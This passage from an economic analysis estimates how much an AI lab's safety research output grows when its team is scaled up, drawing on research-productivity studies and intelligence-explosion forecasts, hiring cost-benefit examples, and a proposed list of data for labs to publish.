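λ is hard to estimate separately because research effort and productivity both grew fairly steadily from 1948 to 2014, by 5.15% and 1.41% a year. A λ of 1 fits those rates, but a λ of 0.5 fits equally well if ideas get harder to find half as quickly. The data give a good estimate of the ratio of the two exponents, roughly a quarter, but little information about either one. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 years of figures contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent years would. A figure for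 "returns to research" taken from this literature may be the ratio rather than λ, so it is worth checking before using it.

Computer chess provides a clearer estimate. Stockfish is a free chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared platform. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests a day as the research effort and the program's efficiency as the output, and found a λ of 0.39 with a standard error of 0.08. At that λ, doubling the research effort would produce 31% more progress, or between 18% and 46% allowing for the error. But the study counted tests, not researchers, and the project may run more tests when it has promising ideas, which would distort the estimate.

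They also tried computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software, counting the people who published on each. The middle estimates ranged from 1.26 to 2.14, but the range for computer vision alone ran from 0.29 to 6.02. Each field's estimate was based on a single growth rate, so these ranges mostly reflect the starting assumptions.

### Penalties in forecasts of AI research

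Forecasters need λ to predict what happens when AI systems join the research staff in large numbers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses 0.6 as its penalty for parallel work. It then assumes that half of software progress comes from people's thinking and half from computing power for experiments, which lowers the exponent for extra researchers on fixed computing power to 0.3, with a range of 0.15 to 0.6. At 0.3, doubling the researchers yields 23% more progress. Forethought says in a footnote that it knows of no good evidence for the 0.6.

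In the same model, having 30 times as many researchers speeds progress up 2.8 times, while having the original number think 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5 times. By the same scaling, a lab whose safety staff worked twice as fast, perhaps with better tools, would make progress 41% faster.

The exponent of 0.3 is probably too low for a safety team with a reasonable supply of computing power. If extra people matter about ten times as much as extra computing power, as Shah guesses, people's share would be about 0.9 instead of half, and the exponent would be about 0.55. For a team as short of computing power as OpenAI's Superalignment researchers were, 0.3 could be closer to correct.

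Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that the two can substitute for each other under one model, but that each needs the other under a second model, which accounts for the growing size of the leading AI systems.

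This disagreement has a fairly small effect on the estimate for a single doubling. Let σ measure how easily people and computing power can replace each other. If the two have equal weight, doubling the people alone multiplies output by 1.46 when σ is 2 and by 1.33 when σ is 0.5. With ten times as many people, the figures are 4.3 and 1.8. The value of σ is therefore crucial for anyone planning to run thousands of research agents, but much less important for a lab adding 50 people.

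A constant λ also becomes harder to believe at that scale. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that any constant λ above zero implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. In his example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, often in several rounds. Trammell concludes that a field's tools and methods for dividing up work limit how many researchers it can use at once, and that better tools raise the limit. He writes that how quickly they raise it has "barely been studied".

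With 100 people instead of 50, safety research would probably still be well below any such ceiling, since a new project rarely has to wait for an old one. Release work may already be close to it, because a lab can't finish the final checks until it has run the tests.

### Do these numbers apply to safety teams?

| Estimate | What it counts as input | What it counts as output | Exponent | Effect of doubling |
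|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, US economy | Research spending divided by wages | Productivity | 1.33 (very uncertain) | 2.5 times |
| Erdil and colleagues, Stockfish | Tests per day | Efficiency of the program | 0.39 | 1.3 times |
| Forethought, parallel work only | AI researchers | Progress in AI software | 0.6 (assumed) | 1.5 times |
| Forethought, fixed computing power | AI researchers | Progress in AI software | 0.3 (assumed) | 1.2 times |
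| Cook and colleagues, UK biology | Members of a research group | Papers | 0.57 | 1.5 times |

None of these estimates comes from a safety team. Most depend on measuring output over many years or across hundreds of groups. Safety teams have no agreed measure of output, labs don't publish their size, and only a few labs have a team big enough to study. The estimates are useful mainly for showing that all three cases above are possible and that the gain could be smaller than in the worst of them. With q at 0.7 and λ at 0.3, for example, doubling the team adds only 17% to its output.

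A lab that uses a published λ also risks counting the same loss twice. Erdil and colleagues note that an extra researcher may be less productive than the average one, and that wage-adjusted spending may not capture the difference. If a study measures headcount or salaries, weaker recruits will lower its estimate of λ. A lab that takes its λ from such a study should set q to 1, because the λ already includes much of the drop in quality. In the biology study, for example, λ is 0.57 partly because groups add students and postdocs but not leaders. With that λ, the gain is 35% if q is 0.7 and 48% if q is 1.

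### When a weak return is still worth the money

A hire who adds a fifth of the old average can still be a good hire. The test is whether

extra output × value of that output > cost of the hire

Anthropic's staff costs in the third quarter of 2026 come to about $1.3 million per employee, annualized. At that rate, the 50th new hire is worth the cost if the average team member's work is worth at least $1.7 million a year in the best case, $3.1 million in the middle case and $6.3 million in the worst.

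The figures in this example are invented to give a sense of scale, because nobody knows what a safety researcher's work is worth. Suppose the lab's models could cause a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, and the team of 50 lowers the yearly chance of it by a tenth of a percentage point. The team's work is worth $1 billion a year, or $20 million per member. Even in the worst of the three cases, the last newcomer adds about $4 million, three times what they cost. If the team lowers the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the average member's work is worth $2 million. The last newcomer then adds about $1.5 million in the best case, which just covers their cost, and less than they cost in the other two.

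The lab may count only its own share of any loss. If that share is a tenth of $1 trillion, the stronger team is worth $2 million per member to the lab and $20 million to the world. The lab would then stop hiring in the middle case, even though each extra researcher would be worth far more to the public than their salary. This may be the best argument for outside money or regulation, and it holds even if returns fall steeply.

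The money could also go to computing power. Shah guesses that an extra dollar does more good spent on people as long as the team's computing bill is more than a tenth of its wage bill. For 50 people at $1.3 million each, that threshold is about $6.5 million a year. If a lab doubles its team without raising its computing budget, computing power may well become the better use of extra money.

### Data that would replace the guesses

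Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) face a similar problem with AI research as a whole in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They model how AI progress feeds back into AI research, gather existing estimates of the key numbers, and provide a wish list of things companies could measure and feasibly publish. In a METR note (2026), two of the co-authors say labs released a lot of useful data over the previous six months but could release much more, and they call the paper's calibration "very loose".

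A similar list for safety teams would be short:

- **Headcount.** Staff numbers each quarter, with research separate from implementation and senior people separate from junior ones. This gives N.
- **Quality of recruits.** Ratings of finished work by reviewers who don't know who did it, grouped by the year each person joined and how highly the lab ranked them when it hired them. Comparing people after the same time in the job gives q.
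- **Output.** Projects finished and safeguards put into use each quarter, including unpublished ones, with a short description so that outsiders can judge their importance.
- **Ramp-up.** How many months pass before new hires work without close help, and how many hours a week seniors spend on them.
- **Computing power.** The team's share, so that a shortage of chips doesn't look like a low λ.

A lab that wants to keep its numbers private could set the first quarter to 100 and publish only the changes, since neither q nor λ depends on the absolute size of the team.

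The lab would still face the problem that Erdil and colleagues had with the US economy. If the team and its output both grow smoothly, the lab can't tell crowding from problems getting harder. Twelve quarters in which team size and output have a correlation of 0.9 contain about as much information as two or three in which they are uncorrelated. The most useful quarters are those in which hiring jumped or stopped for reasons unrelated to the research, such as a company-wide freeze. Comparing units that grew at different times would also help, as would several labs publishing figures in the same format.

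For research agents, a lab could get an answer much sooner. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time and measuring how progress grows with group size. Because the problem starts out equally hard for every group, crowding accounts for much more of the difference in their progress. Anthropic could do this with the ten alignment failures its agents have already worked on, running 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents on each and repeating the runs to average out luck. This would give an estimate of λ for safety work that can be scored reliably, but not for open questions or for people, who take longer to hire and can't all start from the same memory.
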